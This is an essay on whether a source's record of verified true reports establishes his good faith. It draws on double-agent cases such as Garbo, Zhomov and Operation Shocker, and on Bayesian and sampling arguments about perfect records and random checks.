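# Whether a record of verified true reporting can establish a source's good faith

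## What a track record is supposed to show

Intelligence services learn much of what they know from sources, which are people or systems whose reports they rely on without having seen the facts themselves. Before a service acts on a report, it has to decide how far to believe the source. Services commonly judge this by the source's track record, meaning the share of his checked reports that proved true. But a hostile service that secretly directs the source can manufacture such a record by having him pass true reports for months or years, so that the service receiving them will believe a false one when it matters. Counterintelligence officers, who protect their own service against hostile ones, have long had to deal with this problem. People who rely on AI systems face a version of it whenever they can check only part of a system's output.

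Suppose a source has sent the service forty reports over two years. The service could check twenty-five of them against independent evidence (an aerial photograph, an intercepted message, a later event), and all twenty-five were right. Now he reports that an attack will come in the north and not in the south, and nobody can confirm it before the decision is due. His record on the checked reports is perfect, but it is less clear what that record shows.

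For a report to be true other than by luck, the source needs access to the facts and enough competence to observe, remember and report them accurately. He also needs good faith, meaning that he is what he claims to be and is not reporting on an adversary's behalf. Intelligence professionals call this *bona fides*. Mark Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary for US Defense Department staff, collects several official definitions of the phrase. Two define it as a lack of fraud or deceit. The others apply it to the words, signals, documents or actions that strangers use to establish their identity or honesty. The phrase thus covers both the quality and what a person offers as proof of it, and it is just as easy to confuse the two when the proof offered is a track record.

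Checking reports tests access and competence fairly directly. A man who has never been near the naval yard will not describe its docks correctly twenty-five times, and a careless observer will eventually get a number wrong. Correct descriptions show only that somebody had access, though, and that may be the officer who drafted the reports for him. Access and competence also tend to carry over from one report to the next as long as the subject stays similar. A barometer that agreed with a reference instrument on twenty-five days will probably be right on the twenty-sixth, because the way it works doesn't depend on which days anyone checks it. But someone acting in bad faith can decide whether to tell the truth in each report based on whether anyone will find out.

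British intelligence began to label some of these properties separately after the Iraq war. According to *Coming Soon to GCHQ Reports* (2005), an item in the US National Security Agency's internal newsletter SIDToday, the Butler inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction led the British government to require descriptors on all intelligence reports, under the headings of access, identity and reliability. A reader can in principle see from these when a source with an excellent record is passing on something he only heard about, but there is no heading for good faith.

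### The parties, and how a double agent begins

The US military's short definition of a double agent is an agent in contact with two opposing services, only one of which knows about the double contact. The service that knows, called the controller, secretly decides what he reports. The other, called the receiving service, must decide whether to believe him. Begoum (the pen name of CIA officer John P. Dimmer) gives a fuller definition in *Observations on the Double Agent*, a 1962 essay for a CIA journal. His double agent works clandestinely for two services, informs at least one of them about the other, and withholds significant information from one on the other's instructions. Begoum accepts that a double agent may not know he is being manipulated, but thinks such cases are extremely rare.

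This definition's emphasis on withholding matters for track records, because a track record counts what a source reported and not what he left out. A source whose twenty-five reports were all true could still be an agent whose main task is to withhold a single fact: who directs him.

Begoum writes that almost all double-agent cases begin in one of three ways. In one, an agent of a hostile service, known as a walk-in, makes contact in person, by phone, in writing or through a go-between, says whom he works for and offers to work against them. If he means it, his old employer becomes the receiving service, which keeps collecting his reports without knowing that someone else now decides what goes into them.

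Other cases begin when a service detects an adversary's agent and offers him work as a double, under open or implied duress. Begoum doubts that the man's loyalty usually changes with his employment. Many such agents degenerate into what the trade calls "piston agents", who change their attitude with each border they cross. These cases are awkward for the receiving service because the agent reported in good faith until he was caught, as some German agents in wartime Britain did before the British turned them. His earlier checked reports are sound evidence about a situation that has since ended.

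The provocation agent is false from the start. Service A sends him to Service B with the story that he works for A and wants to change sides. He hides the fact that A told him to make the offer, and very likely also hides a second channel, such as another system of secret writing, through which A secretly keeps in touch with him. A false volunteer like this is called a dangle. In a more patient variant, which Begoum calls the stake-out, A works out whom B would most like to recruit, recruits those people first and waits for B to approach them.

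A sincere walk-in and a dangle tell the same story when they first make contact. Grey Dynamics' *The Dangle Technique in the World of Espionage* recounts the case of Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB counterintelligence officer who in 1987 offered the CIA Soviet secrets for money and resettlement in the United States. The CIA badly wanted to know how the KGB had caught so many of its Soviet agents in the preceding years. Zhomov supplied fake records that attributed the losses to luck, CIA mistakes and heavy surveillance. This delayed the discovery of Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who had betrayed the agents. The Americans realized that Zhomov was a dangle only after three years, when he had disappeared following a payment.

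A fabricator invents or inflates information for personal or political gain, usually, according to the definition in Reagan's glossary, "without genuine resources". Begoum does not count him as a double agent, because he works for himself. With no real contact in the ministry he claims to have penetrated, he must guess, embroider or copy from the newspapers. He often cannot tell which of his inventions the service can check, so checking tends to expose him. A double agent is backed by another service, which knows many of the right answers and can supply them. The rule of trusting people whose reports check out therefore works reasonably well against fabricators. A service that has caught a few of them this way may come to expect the same protection against a dangle, where the rule is much less effective.

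### How services write trust down

The Admiralty Code, NATO's grading system, gives every report two marks: a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by pangearesearch, gives the example of a report marked B2, whose source has a strong record and whose content fits with other reporting but has not yet been independently confirmed. Keeping the marks separate is sensible because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true.

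The U.S. Army's *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006) includes a version of the scheme as an appendix. The source grades below are slightly shortened from the manual's wording, as given in the encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*.

| Grade | Label | Doubts about the source | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | None as to authenticity, trustworthiness or competency | Complete reliability |
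| B | Usually reliable | Minor | Mostly valid information |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some | Valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant | Valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competency | Invalid information |
| F | Reliability unknown | Too little information to judge | Too little information to judge |

The top grade requires past reliability and an officer who has no doubt about the source's authenticity and trustworthiness, which comes close to good faith. Doubt can count separately from history, since grades C and D describe the same history and differ only in the doubts. An officer with a bad feeling about a productive source can therefore mark him down. But history is the only evidence the scale mentions, and a well-managed dangle will have a spotless one. A newcomer, honest or not, would normally start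 at F and climb the same way, by having his reports check out.

The letter matters most in cases like that of the man who reports an attack in the north. His report cannot earn a 1, which requires independent confirmation, so the reader has to rely on the source. There is some experimental evidence that people do this. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) gave 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts items with varying combinations of the two marks and asked them to rate each item's accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness. Ratings of trustworthiness depended more on the source's grade than on the information's. However, perceived accuracy, not trustworthiness, consistently predicted whether participants would use an item. Still, a high letter makes an item look more trustworthy,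 so a controller gains something by earning one for his agent.

### The chickenfeed argument

To earn it, the agent needs something to pass. The trade name for this is feed material, also build-up material or chickenfeed: information, usually true but unimportant, that a service gives an agent to hand over so that he keeps or gains value in the other side's eyes. Begoum describes the usual order of events, with build-up material going first and deception later, because the higher an agent stands with the other service the better it will receive his reports. As an argument against trusting a track record, the practice comes to this:

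1. The controller knows which items the receiving service can check, now or later.
2. True items of little value cost the controller little to give away.
3. The controller saves the lie for an important item that the receiving service cannot check in time.
4. So a source under control will be accurate on the checkable items, much as a loyal source would be, and his accuracy there says little about the item that nobody can check.

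A perfect record is poor evidence for deciding whether a source is loyal or controlled, so the receiving service needs other evidence. This does not mean that a source with such a record is a double agent, or that his report about the north is false. The record still has some value as evidence. How much depends on how likely a controlled source would be to produce the same record, and that likelihood falls when the controller's position is weaker than the argument assumes.

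It is often weaker. To know what the other side can check, a controller has to know about that side's other agents, intercepts and photographs, which are among the things it works hardest to hide. Begoum observes that passing information to another service through a double agent takes a great deal of knowledge about that service. A controller who is unsure can stay truthful about anything the other side might conceivably be able to verify. Grey Dynamics says feed material has to be real because the target may already know something related to it, and a false item would give the dangle away. This caution gives the receiving service more true information and leaves the controller fewer opportunities to lie. But the receiving service loses that protection if the controller knows what it can check. In Zhomov's case, the KGB had Ames inside the CIA division that dealt with the Soviet Union, and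 he was extremely well placed to tell it what the Americans could check.

Supplying true information can also be difficult. Grey Dynamics points out that handing real information to an enemy is risky and that getting it declassified is complicated. The internet has made suitable material harder to find, because so much is already public. Begoum adds that good build-up material can lead the hostile service to want more than the controller can supply without giving away too much. He also warns against material that the agent could not plausibly have obtained. A controller therefore has to find truths that are unpublished, worth having, within the agent's apparent access and not very harmful to reveal, and there may be few of those. Some controllers will give up more than that, and Begoum says the Soviets were willing to sacrifice information of real value to establish an important double. Even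 when a volunteer brings secrets so sensitive that his service would surely never part with them, Begoum still lists two possibilities, that the man is telling the truth or that he is attempting a provocation.

The controller may also be passing true reports without planning a later deception. Begoum says double-agent operations serve mainly to learn about the hostile service, and a double can report on its targets, its methods and the officers who run him. Deception is one use among several, and Begoum tells case officers not to attempt it without approval from headquarters. A controller who wants only to watch the other side may pass true but trivial material indefinitely. The warning about the north could then be accurate even though the man who brought it works for the enemy.

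The argument also assumes that the controller decides what the source reports. Begoum thinks control is mostly a matter of degree. An agent doubled against his will can appear to cooperate while signaling to his old service that he is under duress, as some captured agents did in the Second World War. Clumsy pressure can also push a double into confessing everything to the side he is meant to deceive.

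A service that treated the argument as conclusive would have to refuse anyone who might be a dangle. Victor Cherkashin, a former KGB officer quoted in Reagan's glossary, recalled that fear of dangles led both the KGB and the CIA to turn away countless volunteers. Begoum credits volunteers with making possible some of the best American operations, so this precaution probably meant losing valuable sources.

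## How controllers choose and pass true information

During the Second World War, the British security service, MI5, took over German agents in Britain and used them against the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service that had sent most of them. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes how the British produced the true material this work depended on. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised the agents and wrote the book as an internal report in 1945. He judges his own work favourably, but he also records many failures and blames himself and his colleagues mainly for being too cautious.

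### From a German question to an approved answer

An agent's first duty was to answer the Germans' questions. In 1941 and early 1942 they asked about some 288 airfields, air force stations and bombing ranges, and Masterman uses the airfield at Northolt as an example. The agent, or somebody standing in for him, went to learn what he could without being noticed. An official description would have been fuller but less convincing, because no spy could have obtained it.

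MI5 applied this rule to the agent's whole cover life. If he claimed to have a helper in the country, he had to meet an actual person so that he could describe the man under questioning. Masterman had learned the value of this by reading the interrogations of German spies who claimed to have escaped through France and Spain. A spy asked about the ferry at a certain river would describe it, not knowing that travelers crossed there by a bridge.

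The CIA's *Field Double Agent Guide* (1960) reports that hostile services usually asked an agent to explain in detail how he had acquired each significant item and to name everyone who had helped. It therefore prefers that an agent have real access to information rather than receive it from his controller. An agent who has found a fact himself can describe what he did, without needing a made-up story about how he got it.

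MI5 also had to invent reasons for its agents not to know things. In 1941 the Germans came to believe that the parachutist code-named Tate had received £20,000, which would have left him free to travel and with no excuse for failing to answer awkward questions. MI5 had him report that he had taken a job on a farm to avoid military service and could get away only on occasional weekends. An imaginary agent in Liverpool would have been well placed to see the preparations for the landings in North Africa, so MI5 invented his illness and death. It put an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to his widow.

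The controllers next had to work out what the Germans could check. Masterman lists six sources from which the Germans must have learned about Britain: aerial reconnaissance, intercepted wireless traffic, prisoners of war, pre-war knowledge updated from the press, neutral embassies, and agents. MI5 came to control the agents, but for a long time it did not dare to believe this. It had some reason for doubt, because a man recruited by the German consul in New Orleans arrived with instructions to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until a German contact approached him, which suggested that there were agents the British had not found. The officers therefore prepared each message as if an independent spy might contradict it. This assumption turned out to be false, and Masterman regrets the chances for deception that MI5 missed because of it.

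MI5's agents could also contradict one another. In February 1941 the Germans asked the agent Tricycle whether the aircraft firm Vickers had a factory beside the airfield at Hawarden, and in June they asked Tate about the works there. If the two answers had clashed on a point that was easy to check, one or both agents would have lost credibility. If they had matched too closely, they would have looked as if one person had written them. MI5's officers therefore indexed everything they sent through the agents. The files on Garbo, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol García who became their most important agent, grew to more than fifty volumes.

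The Germans' questions gave some guidance about what they already knew. The British captured a German handbook on the British army, dated April 1942, and could see that later questions were meant to fill its gaps. But a question doesn't reliably show that the enemy lacks the answer. The CIA guide warns that a hostile service may begin by asking a new agent about things it already knows well, to test him. If the controller assumes the enemy doesn't know the answer and invents one, the agent will fail the test.

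MI5 could not decide alone how much of a draft answer to give the Germans. It could not judge what a technical detail about an aircraft was worth to the Luftwaffe, and it could hardly reveal the position of a factory that the Germans might bomb the following week. In January 1941 the government therefore set up the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. It brought together MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, the armed services and the home defense authorities, and met weekly until May 1945, 226 times in all. Its members approved messages on behalf of the directors of intelligence, who sat on a higher body called the W. Board. Sir Findlater Stewart, a senior civil official, dealt with civilian subjects, and from 1942 a Foreign Office official dealt with political ones.

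Masterman's first principle is that no message of any kind should go to the enemy without written approval. The approving authority weighed the harm a true item could do against what the agent might later achieve if the Germans went on trusting him. But an agent who ignored a question he could obviously answer would ruin his case. The Air Ministry might strike out three-quarters of a report on Northolt. MI5 then sent what was left and made up the rest as best it could, and the made-up part also needed approval.

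By 1942 some of those involved felt that the approving authorities were deteriorating into censors. Masterman defends the authorities for that period because Britain was on the defensive and had no large operation of its own to hide. But the people giving up secrets wanted to know what they would get in return. He admits that the promise of one great future deception was "always the bait" when MI5 needed to persuade other departments. The American armed services were also reluctant, but according to the CIA officers' guide, they released material far more readily when a case officer could show the likely gain to national security.

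Begoum and the CIA guide both call for careful records of what the controller has released. Begoum wants the records to show when each classified item was cleared and by which department. The guide suggests logging all the agent's reports, including harmless ones, so that the case officer can compare them with what the adversary asked for and notice if the agent has passed something on his own initiative.

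### Wording the message

Reports of approved facts still had to sound like the agent. MI5 gave each agent a case officer who followed his affairs closely enough to know that he ought to be begging for money that week, or that he would emphasize some tanks because a similar report had once earned him praise. It was usually best to let the agent write his own messages, since the Germans could recognize a change from a style such as Garbo's florid prose or Tate's terse telegraphese. MI5 held back some items it would gladly have sent through a particular agent because they didn't fit his usual reports.

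Masterman thought that facts served better than conclusions. A German staff officer learned more from hearing that a division had moved near a northern port, or had received arctic equipment, than from a cabinet minister's indiscreet remark about invading Norway. The best agent was therefore often a man of low rank, such as a seaman or a wireless operator, who reported what he observed and left the Germans to work out what it meant. This also helped the controller, because every fact in the agent's report might still be right even if the Germans drew the wrong conclusion.

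Controllers could also use an agent's messages to influence what the Germans asked next. When the Germans pressed an agent for details of troops in East Anglia that MI5 wanted to conceal, he could mention rumors of important movements in Scotland and offer to go there, and they seldom objected. Because the controller had some say in the choice of subjects, the checked part of an agent's record was not a fair sample of what he might have reported.

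Within these limits the agents told the truth as far as possible. Masterman speaks of "the prime necessity for truth whenever truth is possible". This prepared the way for a later lie. True reports also tend to agree with one another, and an agent questioned about them in Lisbon had less to memorize.

Garbo's early career shows that truth was not indispensable to winning the Germans' trust. From July 1941 until April 1942, before the British took him on, he wrote to the Germans from Lisbon while pretending to be in England. He worked from a guidebook, a map and an out-of-date railway timetable, and he could not convert pence into shillings. He reported what the Germans expected to hear, and many of his guesses were surprisingly close to the truth. They trusted him enough to make elaborate preparations to intercept a convoy to Malta that he had invented. Masterman tells this story himself,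 but it weakens his rule that truth is indispensable. Garbo earned at least some of his credit by being plausible to people who were not checking very hard, so carefully chosen truths cannot explain all of the Germans' later faith in him.

### Four ways to make a true report harmless

A true report does little damage if it is trivial, already known, incomplete or late. British officers passed all four kinds, often in the same message, although Masterman does not present them as a system.

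The simplest method is to pass trivial information. The agent code-named The Snark was a domestic servant, so the Germans could expect little from her beyond retail prices and everyday inconveniences. Another agent exchanged messages with the Germans about his late grandmother's estate, which gave nothing away and, in Masterman's view, must have increased their confidence in him. But trivial reports are weak evidence of a source's access, because they contain facts that many people know. The controller can also misjudge what is trivial. When questions about food prices multiplied in 1941, MI5 concluded that the Germans were trying to measure the effect of their blockade on British morale, which accurate prices would help them do.

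Repeating what the enemy already knows reveals even less. If German aircraft have photographed a dock, an agent who describes it correctly reveals only that he has been there. But it is hard for the controller to be certain what the enemy has seen. He can also pass information that the enemy is bound to discover soon. Before the Normandy landings, the agents identified real Allied units, which the Germans later met in France and could confirm by questioning prisoners. The controller loses only the advantage of keeping the information secret until then, though that advantage can be considerable in the weeks before an invasion.

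Incomplete reports are harder for the receiving service to detect, because every sentence in them may pass a check. An account of Northolt that omits the most important quarter is still accurate about the rest. Masterman considered what MI5 suppressed at least as important as what it conveyed. He judged the North African landings (Torch) primarily a success for security. The cover stories about Norway and northern France had limited effect, but the agents did not disclose the real destination and mostly reported facts consistent with several destinations.

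Some true material fell outside all four methods, because the British wanted the Germans to know it. In 1942 the Admiralty, hoping to deter attacks, asked that agents reveal new defensive measures before the navy introduced them. A receiving service that considers only what the other side lost by passing a report would miss this case, in which the controller gains from being believed.

A controller can safely give away even a major secret if it arrives too late to be used. Before Allied troops landed in North Africa on November 8, 1942, Garbo wrote to the Germans about the operation. His letter contained genuine information and bore a postmark from before the landings, but the British authorities delayed it so that it arrived after the troops were ashore. The Germans could no longer use the information, yet they were impressed that Garbo had known in advance. By the usual account, they replied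 that his reports were magnificent and that they were sorry to have received them too late.

By the Normandy landings on June 6, 1944, Garbo had a wireless set, so a late warning could no longer be blamed on the post. The Allied command allowed him to transmit a warning at about three in the morning, too late for the German army to make much use of it before the first seaborne troops landed at half past six. As the story is generally told, the German operator in Madrid was not listening. Accounts differ on whether he finally answered shortly after six or at about eight. MI5 used the delay to add more true detail to the message, and Garbo then complained bitterly about the negligence of the people he was risking his life for. His standing with the Germans did not suffer, and three days later he sent them the false report that all this had prepared them to believe. Masterman mentions neither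 the letter nor the warning in his chapters on the two operations. Both stories come from later accounts, and the exact hours on D-Day are the least certain part of them.

These reports were so effective because each concerned a very important event and, from its date, looked like a prediction. The Germans could blame the delay on the mail or on their own operator. If they had judged the letter by when it arrived instead of when it was written, it would have earned Garbo very little credit, because newspapers had already reported the landings by then.

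The method does not always work. In March 1941 Tricycle carried to Lisbon a fabricated chart of minefields off the east coast, which he claimed to have got from a naval officer. The Germans thought it out of date and were less impressed than MI5 had hoped. A receiving service can also demand a faster channel. The agent Bronx reported by letter, and the Germans realized that a warning of invasion from her would arrive too late to matter. In March 1944 they gave her a telegraph code in which the amount of money she requested for her dentist would indicate where the landing was coming, so she could no longer blame the post for a late warning.

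### Operation Shocker

The Americans later built an agent's credibility with secrets that appeared much more valuable. In 1959 the FBI, with the Army's permission, approached Joseph Cassidy, a sergeant with no espionage training who worked in the Army's nuclear power office near Washington. Cassidy made contact with a Soviet naval attaché and agreed to sell information to Soviet military intelligence. The operation, code-named Shocker, ran for 23 years. The Soviet requests went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, who decided what he could hand over.

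The Soviets were mainly interested in nerve gas. Cassidy first established himself by supplying genuine data from the American program. By 1964 he could steer the Soviets toward a gas called GJ, which American researchers believed nobody could make stable enough to use as a weapon. He passed more than 4,000 documents about it, which mixed real research with invented research. The Americans hoped that Soviet chemists would waste years and a great deal of money trying to catch up.

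This way of making true information harmless differed from the four the British used. The real research was neither trivial nor late, and much of it was presumably new to the Soviets. Releasing it was safe only if the gas could not be made to work, and the Americans relied on their own failure as evidence of that. If a Soviet chemist had succeeded where they had failed, the material would have helped the Soviets.

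*Cassidy's Run* (2000), by the journalist David Wise, implies that the misleading documents may have contributed, against American intentions, to the Soviet program that produced the Novichok nerve agents. The timing and subject fit, but that is weak evidence, since the Soviet Union had its own nerve-gas research and reasons of its own to seek better weapons. Confirming the claim would take Soviet records, or testimony from the chemists, showing that they had worked from Cassidy's papers. Even then, it would be hard to tell which papers did the harm. The genuine data could have helped directly, and the false claims of American progress could have persuaded Soviet officials that the work was worth funding. Wise's suggestion is best treated as a possibility, but giving the Soviets the papers was risky whether or not they benefited.

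### Access and appetite

Even an agent who reports only what he could plausibly know can lead the adversary to want more than the controller can safely supply, a danger Begoum warns of. The Belgian pilot whom MI5 called Father knew a great deal about aircraft, so the Germans sent him probing technical questions. He could not plausibly claim ignorance, and MI5 could not find answers that were both safe and believable. In June 1943 MI5 gave him a posting overseas, which solved the problem but also ended his usefulness.

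Invented access is no safer. The CIA guide warns that it "may awaken an ungovernable appetite", because if a controller invents a friend in a ministry for his agent, the adversary will soon send questions for that friend. The guide advises the case officer to foresee which subjects will be too sensitive and to cut the agent off from them without telling him. Otherwise the agent may write a dangerous report that the officer has to forbid him to send, and he may send it anyway. If the adversary learns which items the officer cleared and which he blocked, it will see what the officer's side most wants to protect.

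For similar reasons, Begoum advises letting the agent carry out the adversary's assignments by himself in most cases. He also advises against training a double agent in the skills the adversary expects him to use, since a sudden improvement would be suspicious. A controller who wants a believable agent therefore has to accept some mediocre reports. In a receiving service's files, such an agent would look much like an honest agent of moderate ability.

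### Seeing whether the enemy believes it

A controller can follow all these rules and still not know whether the enemy trusts his agent. British codebreakers removed much of this uncertainty by reading the Abwehr's messages. Masterman, who calls the decrypts only "secret sources", says they let MI5 see that the agents' reports went on to Berlin and that the Germans there believed them. MI5 could therefore adjust the supply of true information. At the turn of 1944 it hesitated to use the Polish agent Brutus for the Normandy deception because it feared that the Germans distrusted him. The decrypts showed that they did not, and in January MI5 decided to use him. The codebreaking was so secret that until June 1942 some members of the Twenty Committee had no official knowledge of it and had to discuss agents' reliability without the most relevant evidence.

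Few controllers have had anything comparable, and Masterman did not expect Britain to have such luck again. Controllers without it have to judge by the adversary's behavior. MI5 watched the questions the Germans asked and what they said to agents at meetings abroad. It also regarded the money they supplied, about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945, as a good rough test.

But a service that realizes an agent is working for the other side may keep paying him and asking him questions. One reason Begoum gives is to learn what the other side uses as build-up material and how high up it comes from. The controller would then still be giving away true information, and the adversary would be studying it to learn how the controller chose it.

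## How much each confirmed report adds to the case for loyalty

A receiving service can seldom tell who chose a source's reports or why, but it can estimate how often a loyal source and a controlled one would each build up the same record. The record is strong evidence that the source is loyal if a loyal source would build it up ten times as often, and no evidence either way if both would do so equally often. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, uses the ratio of the two estimates to update the odds that the source is loyal.

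The rule is simplest when stated in odds. An officer who thinks a source 80% likely to be loyal, and 20% likely to be under an adversary's control, is giving odds of 4 to 1 on loyalty. When new evidence comes in, the officer multiplies:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the source is loyal, divided by its probability if he is controlled. A ratio above 1 favors loyalty, and one below 1 favors control. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks.

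Ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, treats these logarithms as weights on a scale. In one of its examples, witnesses who may be lying report the color of a ball drawn from an unidentified box. Two witnesses say white, and each report adds 0.58 to the case for one kind of box. A third says black, which subtracts 0.67. The total is 0.49, which corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 for that kind of box.

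In the same example, the probability that the first witness told the truth rises from 85% to 95% when the second witness agrees. A successful check supports a source's report in the same way, but judging his loyalty requires a separate likelihood ratio.

### Twenty reports out of twenty

Suppose a service thinks a source is 80% likely to be loyal. It has been able to check 20 of his reports, and all 20 were right. Loyal sources also make mistakes, because they miscount or repeat hearsay. If a loyal source in his position is right on 90% of checkable items, he would get two of the 20 wrong on average, and the chance that he gets none wrong is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

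For a controlled source, the chance that a report is true depends on how much true material his controller lets him pass on. A matching controller keeps him right 90% of the time, the same as a loyal source. A stingy controller can't clear enough true material and keeps him right only 80% of the time. A generous controller, who is afraid of being caught in any error, keeps him right 98% of the time. The last column of the table gives the chance that the source's next report is true if it is decisive and nobody can check it in time. This assumes that, on such reports, a loyal source is still right 90% of the time and a controlled source always lies.

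| Controller | Accuracy on checkable items | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Likelihood ratio | Belief in loyalty afterwards | Chance that the decisive report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 90% | 12% | 1 | 80% | 72% |
| Stingy | 80% | 1.2% | 10.5 | 98% | 88% |
| Generous | 98% | 67% | 0.18 | 42% | 38% |

If the controller is a matching one, the officers have learned nothing about the man's loyalty from checking his reports. They should still give his decisive report a 72% chance of being true.

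A record of confirmed reports is evidence of loyalty if the alternative is a stingy controller, although each report adds little. A loyal source is right 90% of the time and this controlled one 80%, so each confirmation multiplies the odds of loyalty by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Twenty confirmations raise the odds from 4 to 1 to about 42 to 1. A failed check would halve the odds, because the controlled source is wrong 20% of the time and the loyal one 10%, so one failure cancels about six confirmations.

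If a controller is generous with true reports, his agent would produce a flawless record two times in three, while a loyal source would do so only one time in eight. Surprisingly, after such a record the source is more likely to be controlled than loyal, and his decisive report is more likely to be false than true.

The last column depends heavily on the assumption that a controlled source always lies when it matters, which need not hold for a double agent whose main job is to watch. If the controller lies on the decisive item only half the time and is otherwise as accurate as before, the chance that the decisive report is true becomes 81% with a matching controller, 89% with a stingy one and 66% with a generous one. With the generous controller, the report is probably true even though the source is probably controlled.

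The controller can also choose how accurate the source's reports are. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. An enemy then has a reason to act like a friend, at least until he gains more by exploiting the trust he has built. A competent controller will therefore aim for the accuracy of a loyal source, and if he succeeds, the ratio is 1. The stingy controller misses that target because he lacks material he can safely release, and the generous controller misses it because he is too cautious. The receiving service can learn about the source's loyalty from the record only to the extent that the controller misses the target.

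### When a flawless record counts against a source

The drop to 42% seems less odd when we consider what a mistake would show. A loyal source gets a checkable item wrong 10% of the time and the generous controller's agent only 2%, so each mistake multiplies the odds of loyalty by five. If the source gets 19 of 20 items right, the probability of loyalty stays at almost exactly 80%, and with 18 right it rises to 96%.

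This result depends on how often loyal sources err, and some are very careful and very well placed. If one loyal source in ten is as accurate as the generous controller's agent, the perfect record lowers belief in loyalty to 51% instead of 42%. If most loyal sources were that accurate, the record would hardly count against the man. An officer who distrusts a source for being too accurate therefore needs some evidence of how accurate loyal sources in that position usually are.

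The service will rarely know which kind of controller it might be facing. Suppose that nine in ten potential controllers are stingy and one in ten is generous. The first confirmed reports raise belief in loyalty from its starting point of 80%, because most controlled sources would soon have made a mistake. Belief peaks at about 89% after 12 confirmed reports, then falls to 86% after 20, 75% after 30 and 57% after 40. It falls because a long perfect run nearly rules out the stingy controllers, and generous controllers produce such runs more easily than loyal sources do.

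Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same rise and fall in other kinds of evidence, including police line-ups in which every witness picks out the same suspect. They start from even odds of guilt and use experimental figures showing that eyewitnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then allow for a small chance that the police have run the line-up so badly that 90% of witnesses will choose the suspect whether he is guilty or not. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased like this, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence than three. If one in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability to 95%. Gunn and colleagues see an early recognition of this problem in the Talmud, which says that the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish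 court, acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously found him guilty.

A biased line-up is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so as more witnesses identify the suspect, belief in guilt drifts back toward its starting point and stops there. By contrast, a source can have a generous controller only if the source is disloyal, so belief in loyalty keeps falling toward zero as the perfect record grows, unless some loyal sources are just as accurate.

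A service still cannot justify holding every possible record against a source. Before the checks begin, its current belief in the source's loyalty must equal the average of the beliefs it might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. If a perfect record would lower that belief from 80% to 42% when the alternative is the generous controller, then learning that the record contains at least one mistake must raise it, here to 91%. An officer who treats a clean record as a sign of control and a flawed one as a sign of fabrication has decided against the source before checking anything.

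The calculations also treat the 20 reports as 20 separate pieces of evidence. If 15 of them describe the same dockyard, and the source saw it on a single visit or the controller cleared a single file about it, they are closer to one piece. Multiplying 20 ratios then exaggerates the result, whether it favours loyalty or counts against it. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) describes a related difficulty in the murder case against Sacco and Vanzetti, two Italian anarchists whom a Massachusetts court convicted in 1921. A likelihood ratio could be derived for each of seven witnesses from what others had said about their credibility, but some accounts of how the evidence fitted together were too complex for this method and needed a computer model of the connections. A spy's file is likely to be at least as complex, so a figure like 10.5 can show whether a record favours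 loyalty and roughly how strongly, but not much more.

### Checks the source cannot foresee

So far the controller has known which items the service could check. Suppose instead that the service waits until the reports are in, picks some at random and keeps its choice secret. The source can't be accurate only in the reports that will be checked, because he doesn't know which they are. The checked reports are then a fair sample of the pool they came from, and ordinary sampling statistics apply.

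If a share *p* of the reports in the pool is false, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, and smaller when *p* is higher. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, describes it as a good approximation to the upper 95% confidence bound, and a very accurate one when *n* is large.

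Doctors use the rule for complications that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reading reports of zero complications in more than 30 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a new policy that has harmed none of its first 100 patients but could still carry a risk of up to 3%. If 20 randomly chosen reports from a source all prove true, up to about 15% of his reports could still be false. After 300 such checks with no falsehoods, the limit falls to 1%.

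A source who makes honest mistakes will rarely pass 300 checks without an error. At 90% accuracy, he would get about 30 wrong. The service could count only deliberate falsehoods, but it would then have to decide which errors were deliberate, and a good controller will make the lies look like mistakes. The bound works best for sources whose honest error rate is very low.

The service can't conclude from the 95% figure alone that it can be 95% sure the source lies less than 1% of the time. It would also need a prior, meaning a belief about the source's rate of falsehood before the checks. If it had considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after 300 checks that found no false reports, the chance that another randomly chosen report was false would be 1 in 302. But that prior is a strange choice for an officer worried about a double agent, because it gives almost no weight to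 the pattern the officer fears, which is a long run of true reports with one lie in it.

Suppose the source has sent 3,000 reports and the service has checked a sample of 300. If 1% of the reports were lies, the service would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time. If there were only one lie, a rate of 0.03%, the service would have a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the service would have to check 2,850 reports. Even checking all 3,000 would not reveal a lie the source has yet to tell.

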